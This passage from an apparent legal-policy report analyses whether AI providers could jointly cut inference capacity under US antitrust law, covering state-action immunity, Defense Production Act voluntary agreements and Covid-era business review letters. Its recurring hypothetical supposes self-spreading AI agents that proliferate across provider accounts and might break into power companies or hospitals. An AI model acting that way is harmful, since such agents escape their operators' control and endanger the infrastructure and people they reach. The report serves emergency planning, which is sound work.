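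Even if an output limit survives an antitrust challenge, the government may still owe compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay growers for raisins it physically took under a later federal programme. The Court distinguished this from limiting how many raisins growers could sell, so an order to serve less AI inference would probably not require compensation as a physical taking.

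### Clear policy and active supervision

*Parker* left open how much a state must do when private companies run part of the scheme. The Court answered in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). California required wine producers to file price schedules and forbade wholesalers to sell below them. Midcal, a wholesaler, had sold 27 cases of Gallo wine too cheaply. The Court held that a restraint of this kind is immune only if it meets two conditions:

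- The state has clearly stated a policy of replacing competition.
- The state actively supervises what the private companies do.

California's wine law met the first condition but failed the second, because the state enforced whatever prices the producers chose without checking whether they were reasonable.

Later cases tightened the supervision requirement. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers had filed joint rates that took effect unless state officials objected, and in two of the states the officials often did little checking. The Court required evidence that officials had actually reviewed the rates. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), it denied immunity to a state board of mostly practising dentists that had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Because the members were regulating their own competitors, a government official with no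 stake in the market had to supervise them. A state AI board staffed by people on leave from the labs would need the same kind of supervision.

A state doesn't always have to compel companies to coordinate for them to be immune from antitrust law. In *Southern Motor Carriers v. United States* (1985), the Court protected trucking firms that jointly proposed rates in states that permitted it, because public commissions had the final say. European law is stricter, as the case about Italian match manufacturers showed.

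### Could California or New York order throttling?

The simplest version would be a state statute requiring each provider to cut inference by a stated amount in a defined emergency. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court held that landlords who obeyed a city's rent ceiling had not conspired, because the city had imposed it. The same reasoning should protect providers that obey a state order to cut inference to 60%.

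*Midcal* would matter more if the state approved a plan that the providers had written. A law that only required developers to publish safety plans or report incidents wouldn't establish the state policy of restricting competition that *Midcal* requires, since companies can do both without competing any less. A governor's general emergency powers might not establish one either. The Court held in *Community Communications v. Boulder* (1982) that a broad grant of self-government didn't show that Colorado intended its cities to restrict competition. The legislature would do better to say explicitly that officials may approve joint limits on AI capacity.

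Supervision within an afternoon is possible but would take preparation. The supervisor would need the providers' data on infected accounts, enough expertise to question a 40% figure, and the power to order 20% instead. If the supervisor simply signed whatever arrived by email, the arrangement would look a lot like California's wine scheme.

Federal law could also block state limits on AI services. Congress could forbid them, and a valid federal order to keep serving hospitals or the military would override a conflicting state cut. Federal disapproval alone wouldn't be enough. In *Parker*, Stone was willing to assume that a federal raisin order would have displaced California's programme, but nobody had issued one. In 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law restricting oil drilling because the US government hadn't shown that it was likely to prove an actual conflict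 with federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Denies Government's Bid To Prevent California From Limiting Oil Development* (2026).

Interstate commerce is probably the bigger difficulty. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer that states may not burden that trade too heavily even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. California's raisin programme survived although about 95% of the crop left the state. It applied before packers processed and shipped the fruit, and Stone saw the growers' troubles as a local problem that California was well placed to solve.

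Inference has no equivalent stage. A customer in Ohio may send a request to a Californian company that answers it within seconds from a data centre in Virginia. California could most easily justify limits on service to its own residents or on computers inside its borders, as oil states regulated their own wells. But if a tenth of a provider's customers live in California, cutting their service by 40% reduces the provider's total output by only 4%, and the agents could continue almost undisturbed elsewhere.

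An order reaching beyond the state would be more effective but easier to challenge in court. The Supreme Court gave states some support in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. But that law governed sales in California, while an order to stop serving customers in Ohio would directly control transactions outside the state. The state would also struggle to argue that agents spreading across the internet are a local problem.

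A provider could respond to a California order by cutting service nationwide. If it decided this on its own, perhaps because it couldn't separate Californian traffic quickly enough, there would still be no agreement. If the four providers agreed among themselves to extend the cut to the other 49 states, California's order would not protect the extension.

### When an official telephones

Suppose that, instead of issuing an order, a White House official telephones the four providers' heads of security at noon, one at a time, and urges each to slow down. If each provider then makes its own decision, the calls raise no more of an antitrust problem than a public alert. If the official adds that the other three have promised to go to 60%, the calls start to resemble *Toys "R" Us*, because the official is carrying assurances between competitors. A conference call is worse still, because each company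 can hear its rivals agree.

The official's encouragement wouldn't make the agreement lawful. Arnott had a signed letter from a cabinet member that cited a statute and used the word "authorizing", but the companies still went to trial and lost. A call from a governor's office would give no more protection. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), lawyers defended their minimum fees partly by pointing to the state's involvement in regulating the profession. The Supreme Court said it isn't enough for state action to have "prompted" a restraint.

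Encouragement might still help in a criminal case. Prosecutors would hesitate to charge executives for doing what the White House had asked, and a jury might doubt that the executives had criminal intent. Courts have also sometimes protected defendants after a responsible official told them their conduct was legal. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out a protester's conviction for demonstrating near a courthouse because the police had approved the location. But a request to slow down gives no assurance that doing so is legal under antitrust law. Even such an assurance wouldn't bind customers suing for treble damages.

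A provider that gets the call can usefully ask which statute authorizes the official to order a cut, and whether a written order is coming with a percentage and an end time. The official may have an answer, because federal law provides for some binding orders and for formal emergency agreements. If not, the provider can ask for everything the government knows about the agents, decline to hear what its rivals are planning, and write down its own reasons for what it does next.

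## Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives federal officials a formal way to bring rival companies together in an emergency. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. Companies that join a government-sponsored *voluntary agreement* under section 708, and keep to it, have a defence if someone sues or prosecutes them under antitrust law. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* had little more than a letter from a cabinet member. Section 708 requires much more from the government and the companies, but courts have to recognize the protection it provides.

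### How an agreement takes effect

The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. The president finds that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
2. The president can delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official, the sponsor. At least ten days before talking to companies, the sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC. The Attorney General must also approve the talks.
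3. The sponsor issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, and publishes them at least 30 days before they take effect.
4. The sponsor chairs the meetings at which companies draft the agreement, with the Attorney General and the FTC's chair or their delegates present. The government announces each meeting seven days ahead and keeps a verbatim transcript. The public may attend unless the sponsor closes the meeting for a recognized reason, such as protecting military or trade secrets.
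5. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends Congress a copy.
6. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds in writing that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably do the job, and that the job needs an agreement at all.

The agreement then lasts five years, and the sponsor and the Attorney General can renew it by repeating the last two steps. The companies can also adopt a *plan of action*, a documented method for carrying out the agreement. For example, AI providers might agree in general terms to contain harmful agents together, and specify in the plan how much to cut capacity and for how long. A plan needs the same certification and finding as the agreement.

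The president's finding can be short. The June 2026 finding on munitions gives one sentence of reasons, citing limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks, then delegates the work to the Secretary of War (Federal Register, 2026). Officials said it would let defence companies cooperate on missile production in ways that might otherwise break antitrust law (The Washington Times, 2026).

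The Attorney General's finding would be much harder to get for joint throttling. The Justice Department would ask why the providers couldn't just block the agents they recognized, or cut capacity separately under their own published triggers. A plan that began with sharing technical fingerprints and moved to a joint cut only if the agents kept spreading would be easier to approve than an automatic 40% cut.

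Once the agreement is running, participants must keep minutes and other records and let the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC inspect them. A federal employee attends every meeting. The public can also see the records, except for classified information, trade secrets and a few other categories. The providers would want to use those exceptions, because anyone who knew the exact trigger for a cut could keep the agents just below it.

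### What the antitrust defence covers

The defence applies to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. It therefore works against state attorneys general and customers seeking treble damages, who can sue even if the Justice Department has promised not to. It also covers the talks that produce an agreement.

Section 708 could protect the kind of safety conversations for which Amodei wanted a waiver, but only with the government in the chair.

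A company that relies on the defence has to prove that:

- it was helping to develop an agreement that the president initiated, or carrying out one that the government had approved;
- it followed the statute, the sponsor's rules and the agreement's terms; and
- when carrying out an agreement, it did something that the agreement or plan specified or that fell within its scope.

The president or the sponsor must also have authorized and "actively supervised" the agreement, a condition much like the second half of the *Midcal* test for state schemes. If the approved plan lets providers cut to 60% of normal capacity and they agree to cut to 50%, they have no defence for the extra ten percentage points.

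A plaintiff can defeat the defence by showing that a company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. Before 1991 the company had to show that it had acted in good faith. Congress then rewrote the defence to put the burden of proving purpose on the plaintiff.

The sponsor or the Attorney General may also terminate or change an agreement in writing at any time, without warning. The companies then lose the defence for any later action the agreement no longer covers, so providers would need engineers ready to restore service as quickly as they had cut it.

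Companies with a valid defence could still be sued, and would have to hire lawyers and produce evidence. The transcripts and written approvals would make their case much easier to prove than if it depended on memories of a conference call. The defence has no effect on European law, under which a voluntary American agreement wouldn't count as the legal compulsion that can excuse companies.

### Broken service guarantees

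Section 708 contains a separate defence for companies sued for breach of contract. The breach must result "predominantly" from something the company did during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement or plan. The company must still limit the customer's losses as far as it can.

This could be worth a lot to providers with guaranteed service levels. Suppose a provider promises a business customer that 99.9% of its requests will succeed each month. If 40% of requests fail for 72 hours of a 720-hour month, the monthly success rate falls to 96%. If the contract refunds a quarter of the bill when the rate is below 99%, a customer paying $100,000 a month could claim $25,000, and a thousand such customers could claim $25 million.

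The defence would let the provider contest those refunds, but the provider would have to show that the joint cut was the main cause of the lost requests. The defence would not help if a failure in the provider's own software that week had caused most of them. The provider would also have to do what it reasonably could for customers, perhaps by running their overnight jobs after the cut ended or warning them early enough to use a backup.

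The defence covers only breach of contract. Subscribers could still bring misleading-advertising claims like those in the case about Claude's usage limits. Providers that want to keep their customers may pay the refunds anyway.

### The oil companies in the Suez crisis

In July 1956 Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal, which carried much of Western Europe's oil. The US government already had a voluntary agreement with oil companies about foreign supplies, and on 10 August it approved a plan of action in case the canal closed. The plan created the Middle East Emergency Committee, in which more than a dozen American oil companies could share information on supplies and tankers and plan new routes.

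Egypt blocked the canal at the start of November, after Israel, Britain and France attacked. The committee was ready, but President Dwight Eisenhower held it back until 30 November because he wanted Britain and France to withdraw their troops. AI providers would face the same risk, since a sponsor could delay an approved throttling plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

The committee helped redirect tankers and get oil from the Americas to Europe. In the United States, the price of crude rose by about 35 cents a barrel in January 1957. At Senate hearings, critics accused the companies of profiting from the emergency and sending Europe too little crude. The Texas Railroad Commission was slow to raise its production quotas, which added to the shortage. In 1958 the Justice Department charged 29 oil companies with conspiring to raise prices, but a federal judge acquitted them in 1960.

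The prosecution was about prices in the United States, not the committee's plan to move oil to Europe. But the companies' experience suggests that a throttling plan should deal with prices explicitly, for example by freezing them during the cut. Otherwise, a provider that raised its prices while supply was short could face the same accusation, and its defence would not cover the increase.

Congress made the procedure much stricter in 1975. It replaced the old exemption with the good-faith defence that applied until 1991, and added most of the rules on meetings, transcripts and monitoring, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The Suez committee predates these changes, so it shows how useful a plan written in advance can be, but not how quickly the government could approve one now.

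### FEMA's pandemic agreement

The Covid-19 pandemic is a better guide to how quickly a voluntary agreement can be made today. On 27 March 2020 President Trump delegated the section 708 powers for the pandemic to two cabinet secretaries, one of whom oversaw the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA held a public meeting with industry in May. Its agreement on making and distributing critical healthcare supplies took effect on 17 August, 143 days after the delegation.

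The agreement let manufacturers and distributors work with the government to determine who needed supplies and how to deliver them. The companies also needed a plan of action, and the first one, for masks, gowns and other protective equipment, wasn't final until 7 December. That took another 112 days, for a total of 255. Companies that couldn't wait could seek a business review letter from the Justice Department, which was much faster.

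FEMA wrote its agreement during the disaster, and health supplies involved far more companies than the four providers in the throttling example. Later plans could build on the same agreement, and FEMA completed four of them together in May 2021. A small group of providers could probably move faster than the mask makers did, but even a tenth of the time would be more than 25 days.

### The nuclear fuel consortium

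The Energy Department followed the same process in 2025, although there was no disaster. An executive order in May directed the department to seek voluntary agreements with American nuclear companies because the country did not have enough fuel of its own. The United States depended on Russia for some uranium processing and was due to ban Russian enriched uranium after 2027, according to S&P Global (2025).

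On 22 August the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain* (2025) announced the consortium. The department offered members "defense from antitrust laws when certain criteria are met", as quoted in Nuclear News' *DOE-NE's newest fuel consortium includes defense from antitrust laws* (2025). It first had to write its own procedural rules, which it published that month. It held a public meeting on 23 October and released a draft agreement on 17 November. The public had one week to comment, according to the Department of Energy's *DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment* (2025).

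The Justice Department's notice on the agreement appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 19 December, 119 days after the announcement and about seven months after the executive order. A notice on a revised agreement followed in the Federal Register (2026) the next April.

The consortium is open to any private American company. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 7* describes a steering committee of industry members and officials from several agencies, including the Justice Department and the FTC. Members must keep their records and communications about the agreement for five years.

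AI providers could copy much of this structure. The antitrust agencies would already know the plan and the people involved when an emergency began, and smaller providers could join. But the consortium aims to increase the supply of fuel, which is much easier to reconcile with antitrust law than cutting AI capacity.

### A parallel defence for oil emergencies

Oil companies have a similar defence under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the United States and other oil-importing countries created the International Energy Agency (IEA) and agreed to share oil in a severe shortage. The governments needed the companies to move the oil, so Congress let American companies carry out approved plans together without breaking antitrust law. It also protected them from some claims for breach of contract. Section 708 doesn't apply to this IEA work, because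 the 1975 statute has its own procedure.

The IEA agreement is a useful model because the governments agreed in advance on the size of the cuts and what triggers them. If the member countries as a group lose at least 7% of their normal oil supply, each must reduce consumption by 7%, and by 10% if the loss reaches 12%. The agreement also has rules for sharing the remaining oil.

An AI agreement could set similar thresholds. Providers might cut inference by 20% if self-spreading agents appeared in 1% of accounts across the four companies, and by 40% if they appeared in 3%. These percentages are illustrations, and good ones would be hard to choose. Governments had decades of oil consumption figures when they wrote the IEA rules, but nobody has comparable experience of AI agents spreading across several providers.

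### Does "national defense" cover an AI emergency?

The Act's definition of national defence extends beyond the armed forces to energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure includes any system, "physical or cyber-based", whose loss would seriously harm national security, the economy or public health. Emergency preparedness covers accidents as well as attacks, so the government wouldn't have to show that an enemy had released the agents.

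Presidents of both parties have used this breadth. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) criticizes an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that lets presidents subsidize favoured industries. *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (Farber, 2026) discusses how far the Act extends into energy. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order under the Act that required AI developers to report safety test results for their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

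Agents breaking into power companies or hospitals would almost certainly qualify as a direct threat. Agents only running up bills and sending spam from customers' accounts would be a weaker case, unless they threatened something more important. But the president only has to find that conditions "may" pose a direct threat, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess a president on national security, so a challenge to an AI agreement would have a better chance if it attacked the Attorney General's finding or a missed step in the procedure.

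### Can the Act be used to cut supply?

Most agreements so far were made to produce more of something or to move it to where people needed it. A plaintiff could quote the heading of section 708, which still refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply", against a plan to limit AI capacity.

The section's wording is broader. Until 2009 it described agreements that would help defend the country through preparedness programmes and expanding supply beyond essential civilian needs. Congress replaced that passage with "national defense", according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Courts normally give a law's text more weight than its heading, so a plan to cut AI capacity could qualify if it served national defence.

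An early use of section 708 supports this reading. In March 1951, when inflation was high during the Korean War, the Federal Reserve started a programme in which banks, insurers and other lenders agreed to restrict credit. They turned down loans that would do little for defence or essential production. These competitors had agreed, with the government's approval, to supply less of what they sold.

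Congress banned the approval of new credit agreements after June 1952, but removed the ban in 1969. The ban suggests that lawmakers were uneasy about lenders jointly limiting credit. It also suggests that they thought section 708 allowed such agreements, since otherwise they would not have needed to ban them.

The government could strengthen the case by describing the plan as an allocation of scarce computing power. During the cut, the providers might reserve capacity for hospitals, the military and the engineers hunting the agents, while reducing service for everyone else. FEMA likewise used its agreement to help decide where limited supplies should go. But the plan should still state its main purpose, which would be to leave the agents with less computing power, because a defence that depends on the terms of an approved agreement is safest when those terms accurately describe what the companies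 will do.

### Activating a plan within hours

A new agreement would take too long in a 72-hour emergency, because the sponsor must normally consult for ten days before any talks with companies. Section 708 has a faster procedure when an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". If the president personally decides that a specific agreement is necessary, the sponsor can skip the ten-day consultation and publish some of the required notices later.

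The faster procedure wouldn't be enough for the providers. It applies only after an event has damaged infrastructure, while throttling may be meant to prevent that damage. It also still requires the Attorney General to find in writing that nothing less anticompetitive would work.

An agreement written in advance is much more promising. The government has used this approach in shipping since 1997, through the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement. Shipping companies commit part of their capacity to the military, which can call on it in three stages as a crisis grows. AI providers could make a similar agreement, leaving only the decision to use it for when an emergency occurs.

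| Requirement | Before the emergency | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to national defence | The president makes the finding | No new finding |
| Agreement and plan | The sponsor certifies both; the Attorney General makes the required finding | The sponsor confirms that the trigger has occurred and chooses a cut within the plan's limits |
| Meetings | The providers name people who can join at short notice | A federal employee joins the call; the sponsor notifies the Attorney General, the FTC and Congress first |
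| Public notice | The sponsor publishes the rules and whatever parts of the plan it can | If the call is closed to the public, the sponsor publishes a notice within ten days |
| Ending the cut | The plan sets the conditions for restoring service | The sponsor ends the cut when engineers can isolate the agents |

Once these steps are complete, the providers could probably start within an hour or two. They would also have to rehearse, because a plan is of little use if the only official allowed to activate it cannot be reached, or if a provider's engineers have never tried to reduce inference to 60% without taking hospitals offline.

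The Attorney General would have to approve the plan without knowing the details of the emergency. If the plan allowed any cut the sponsor wanted, the Attorney General would have difficulty finding that nothing less anticompetitive would work, but a fixed percentage might prove too high or too low. The best compromise is probably a range of cuts, with larger ones allowed only under stated conditions. The sponsor could then ask for a 20% cut first and review it every few hours.

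Section 708 also doesn't force any provider to join. The rules require participants to be reasonably representative of the industry, but if four providers signed, a fifth could stay out and sell to the customers they turned away. If the agents moved to the fifth provider as well, the government would need a way to compel it to cut capacity.

### Section 707 and government orders

Other parts of the Act let the president give binding orders. Title I allows the government to put its own contracts ahead of other business and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. An order to reserve computing power for hospitals and the military would fit that language fairly well, but it is more doubtful whether an order simply to serve fewer customers would.

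Under Section 707, nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" that result directly or indirectly from obeying a rule, regulation or order under the Act. This holds even if a court later decides that the order was invalid, so a provider could obey immediately and leave the legal challenge to someone else. The protection doesn't cover orders under other laws, such as export controls.

Courts have read section 707 as protecting companies from claims, but not as requiring the government to cover their losses. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military used in Vietnam, had produced it partly under orders backed by the Defense Production Act. After settling with veterans who said it had made them ill, two manufacturers asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that section 707 didn't entitle them to reimbursement. A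 provider that settled with customers after an emergency could also be denied reimbursement.

An informal government request may sometimes excuse a broken contract. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued an aircraft manufacturer over late deliveries during the Vietnam War. The government had pressed the manufacturer to put military work first, often without a formal order. A federal appeals court overturned the judgment for the airline and accepted that such pressure could excuse the delays. Providers are unlikely to get the same leniency in an antitrust case, given the outcome of *Socony-Vacuum*.

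Section 707 may not cover antitrust claims, because section 708 provides that the Act creates no antitrust defence except the one for voluntary agreements. A company that obeys an order on its own would rarely need such a defence, since it hasn't agreed to anything with a rival. But if the government ordered one provider to cut capacity and the other three agreed to match it, section 707 would not protect the three, and the first would also be at risk if it had joined their agreement.

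### Which parts of the Act expire

Congress made some parts of the Act permanent and has to keep renewing the rest. Sections 707 and 708 are permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The power to issue priority and allocation orders is temporary, and so is the section that defines national defence. If that section lapsed, it could cause arguments about the scope of section 708.

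In 1953 Congress let the Act's original powers to requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labour disputes and regulate consumer credit expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The remaining temporary powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The Energy Department held its public meeting on the nuclear fuel agreement during the 2025 lapse, which shows that it considered section 708 still usable.

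Congress later renewed the temporary parts until 30 September 2026, then extended them to 11 December in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In early December 2026 the powers were therefore still in force, but were due to expire within days unless Congress acted again.

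Congress was also considering a longer renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would reorganize the Act and change how the government runs it. The bill would renumber section 708 as section 308, according to congress.wiki. If the temporary powers lapse again, officials could still sponsor a throttling agreement among willing providers, but they would need another law to order a cut.

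## Fast clearance during the Covid-19 pandemic

FEMA needed 143 days to put its pandemic agreement under section 708 into effect. During the same months, the Justice Department took about a week each to tell several groups of rival companies that it didn't plan to sue them. It did this through business review letters, which are much quicker than a section 708 agreement but protect companies from far fewer potential plaintiffs. The European Commission and the British government also found faster ways to clear cooperation between companies. Most of these clearances went to companies trying to increase supply, but one American letter concerned the mass killing of pigs, and a few European measures let farmers agree to produce less.

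### What a business review letter promises

A company can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing whether a plan would get it sued. The Division may refuse to consider the request. Otherwise, according to the Department of Justice's *Introduction to Antitrust Division Business Reviews* (2013), it generally gives one of three answers: it doesn't presently intend to sue, it declines to say, or it will sue if the company goes ahead.

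The companies must disclose everything relevant, including any oral side agreements. The answer covers only the companies that joined the request, so it would not cover a fifth AI provider that joined a throttling plan later.

Some rules in the Department of Justice's *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* would be awkward in an emergency. The Division considers only proposed conduct, so companies are supposed to ask before they start. It can't clear a plan by telephone, because companies may rely only on a written letter from the head of the Division or a delegate. The Division also makes the request public along with its answer, and releases the supporting documents within 30 days unless the companies show good cause to withhold them.

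A favourable letter states what the Division intends on the day it signs. A federal court in Rhode Island held in 1962 that such a "present intention" doesn't give companies future immunity, and the Division remains free to sue. However, it has never brought a criminal case against companies that got a favourable letter after full disclosure. That record would matter a lot to executives who might otherwise face up to ten years in prison.

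In civil matters, a change of administration can weaken a letter. In 2015 the Division told the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, that it wouldn't challenge the group's new patent policy. In September 2020, under a different president, the Division wrote again to say that people had wrongly read the first letter as an endorsement and that some of its analysis was out of date. The next administration downgraded the second letter.

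State attorneys general and customers can sue even if the Division doesn't intend to, so the subscribers in the 72-hour example could still claim their $120 million. The law firm White & Case, which represented the pork producers, wrote that these letters offer "strong defenses to private civil cases". That seems optimistic for a joint output cut. Under the rule of reason, a letter might help persuade a judge that an agreement had real benefits, but a judge who applied the per se rule wouldn't weigh those benefits.

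### Seven days instead of several months

The Division normally takes months to answer a request. For joint ventures and exchanges of information, it aims to answer in 60 to 90 days if the companies include a long list of documents. The Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* describes these periods as "targets, not deadlines".

The American Antitrust Institute's *Designing an Effective Pandemic Response That Minimizes Lasting Harm to Competition* recounts that the Justice Department and the FTC announced a faster procedure on 24 March 2020, 11 days after President Trump declared a national emergency. The agencies promised to answer requests about public health and safety within seven days of receiving all the necessary information. The Justice Department's answers would last one year, and companies could ask for an extension. The department's *Business Reviews* page also lists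 an expedited procedure for hurricanes, so the idea wasn't entirely new.

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission recognized in their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19* that some companies couldn't wait even a week. They gave examples of cooperation that would usually be lawful without a letter, such as sharing technical know-how rather than company data on prices or output. They warned that they would still pursue agreements that restrained competition through "decreased output".

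Five of the letters show how the procedure worked:

| Companies | Subject | Request | Answer | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five medical distributors | Masks, gowns and medicines | 30 March 2020 | 4 April 2020 | 5 |
| AmerisourceBergen | Medicines | 14 April 2020 | 20 April 2020 | 6 |
| National Pork Producers Council | Killing unsaleable pigs | 8 May 2020 | 15 May 2020 | 7 |
| Six drug companies | Factories for antibody treatments | 15 July 2020 | 23 July 2020 | 8 |
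| Four plasma companies | Quality rules for donated plasma | 5 January 2021 | 12 January 2021 | 7 |

A sixth letter went to an association of hair braiders on 27 October 2020, according to *Expedited Antitrust Review of COVID-19-Related Requests* (2021). The Department of Justice reports in its *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19* that its staff met the seven-day target every time. The drug companies waited eight days from the date on their request, so the seven days presumably began a little later, once the department had all the information it needed. AI providers would have trouble supplying that information in the first hours of an emergency, because they would still be finding out what was happening.

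### More supply, under supervision

The medical distributors wanted to help FEMA find protective equipment abroad and send it to the worst-hit places. Makan Delrahim, who then ran the Antitrust Division, listed their commitments in *McKesson Corporation, Owens & Minor, Inc., Cardinal Health, Inc., Medline Industries, Inc* (Delrahim, 2020). They promised not to use their cooperation to raise prices or reduce output or quality. They also promised to make all reasonable efforts to give competitively sensitive information only to the government agency that asked for it, and to stop cooperating once the shortages ended. Lawyers from the Antitrust Division regularly took part in meetings about the work.

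Delrahim explained that federal agencies are outside antitrust law and that courts have sometimes extended this protection to private companies. To qualify, companies must be compelled to cooperate by either a deal with an agency or a clear federal policy, and an agency must supervise what they do. The department promised not to challenge pandemic work that met these conditions. The companies would make any decisions about prices or output only at FEMA's direction.

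Joint throttling has its best chance of a favourable letter under this reasoning. It would come much closer to meeting the test if an agency chose the 60% figure itself and supervised the cut than if the agency merely endorsed a figure the providers had chosen. But the test rests on a handful of lower-court decisions, and a judge hearing a customer's lawsuit could decide that the providers had not been compelled to take part. *Socony-Vacuum* would be the obvious case to cite against them.

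The department was flexible about what counted as federal direction. AmerisourceBergen was distributing medicine from the national stockpile before it had a formal contract with the government. In *AmerisourceBergen Corporation Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure* (Delrahim, 2020), the department accepted that the company was acting within a clearly defined federal programme. The government told the company how much medicine it would receive and where to send it, but did not share its instructions to other distributors. An agency could likewise instruct AI providers one at a time, without passing any company's plans to its rivals.

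Because of the emergency, Delrahim also agreed to review work that had already begun. That exception would matter to providers that had to throttle before requesting review, but granting it was at his discretion.

Approval in the two later medical letters depended heavily on increasing supply. The drug companies in *Eli Lilly and Company, AbCellera Biologics, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech, and GSK* (Delrahim, 2020) wanted to tell one another how much factory capacity they might make available for Covid-19 antibodies. Rivals can use such information to collude. Delrahim allowed the exchange because it would probably expand output, and because the companies wouldn't discuss prices or the output of their other biological drugs. In *Request for COVID-19-Related Business Review Letter* (Delrahim, 2021), he reserved the per se rule for agreements that always or almost always tend to raise price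 or reduce output. The plasma companies' plan was meant to produce more treatments, so he applied the rule of reason. A joint 40% cut in inference would reduce output, so it would fall under the per se rule.

Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Clears Big U.S. PPE Distributors to Cooperate* (2020) raised the concern that companies in concentrated markets might find it easier to coordinate after the emergency, having practised during it. AI providers that had jointly cut service would likewise know how quickly their rivals could reduce and restore it.

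### Killing pigs that the plants could not take

By the end of April 2020, outbreaks among workers had shut down about 44% of American pork-processing capacity. Farmers raise pigs to reach market weight just as a plant is ready for them. Once a pig grows beyond about 330 pounds, it is too big for the equipment and nobody will buy it.

The pork industry's main association estimated in its *Urgent COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter* (National Pork Producers Council, 2020) that farmers would have to kill about 700,000 pigs a week. The industry normally slaughtered around 510,000 a day, so this was about 27% of the number slaughtered in a normal five-day week. Few farmers had the equipment or knowledge to kill and dispose of so many animals.

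The Council wanted to help farmers find equipment, explain the relevant laws and methods, and take part in planning central sites. It would pass on forecasts of how many pigs each site could handle a day. It expected discussions between competitors to include officials or take place at their direction. The Council also made four promises:

- Each farmer would decide alone whether to kill pigs.
- The Council would not arrange any discussion of prices, and would ban the subject from meetings of competitors.
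- Nobody would use the cooperation to profiteer.
- The work would end when it was no longer needed, probably within about six months.

Its main economic argument was that the plan wouldn't reduce the number of pigs farmers could sell. Suppose farms have 100 pigs ready and the plants can process only 73. Killing the other 27 doesn't change the amount of pork in the shops. The argument fails if farmers also kill a 28th pig, which a plant would have bought. Pig prices had collapsed, so farmers as a group might have gained from doing that. But a farmer deciding alone has no reason to destroy an animal that will still fetch a decent price. Letting each farmer decide how many pigs to kill therefore removed the means of running a cartel.

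In *National Pork Producers Council Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure*, Delrahim (2020) cleared the plan. Farmers could work together under the direction and supervision of the Agriculture Department or state authorities. A federal coordination centre could tell them where to take their pigs, but each farmer would "unilaterally decide" how many to kill. The Council could also share information about methods, equipment and good practice with its members, even without government direction.

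On output, Delrahim relied on the understanding that nobody would use the programme to kill more pigs than necessary. It covered only animals that had become unsaleable because plants had lost capacity. He wrote that the department would have "serious concerns" about coordination that facilitated price-fixing or output restrictions, and he singled out meat processors as an example. Buyers had already been suing the largest pork processors since 2018 over an alleged conspiracy to limit supply.

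The letter would last a year. Delrahim noted that the expedited review was less thorough than usual, and he reserved the right to sue if the plan proved anticompetitive in purpose or effect.

The letter covered how and where farmers would kill their pigs, but never allowed them to agree on how many. This limits its value as a precedent for joint throttling, though it appears to be the closest American one because competitors cooperated with government help to destroy what they produced. A similar letter for AI providers would let them share ways of isolating infected accounts, or of reducing service without cutting off hospitals. An agency could help move hospitals to a provider with spare capacity. Each provider would still have to choose its own level of service, so the letter would not cover the agreed figure of 60%.

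The economic argument doesn't carry over well either, because customers would have bought most of the inference that the four providers withheld. The service going to infected accounts is more like the unsaleable pigs, and the department might accept a plan to shut down only those accounts. But in the 72-hour example, nobody can yet tell which accounts are infected.

### The medical countermeasures exemption

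Since 2006 the United States has also had a statutory antitrust exemption for some health emergencies. Under the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the health secretary can chair meetings of companies that develop vaccines, drugs and other products to counter pandemics or attacks. The government keeps a full transcript, and companies don't violate antitrust law by attending.

Any agreement that comes out of the meetings needs separate approval. The health secretary sends it to the Attorney General, who consults the FTC's chair and has 15 working days to decide, with the option of ten more. The Attorney General can exempt conduct only if any substantial harm to competition is reasonably necessary to make the product available. Unlike a review letter, an exemption protects companies that stay within the agreement from antitrust suits by customers as well as by the department.

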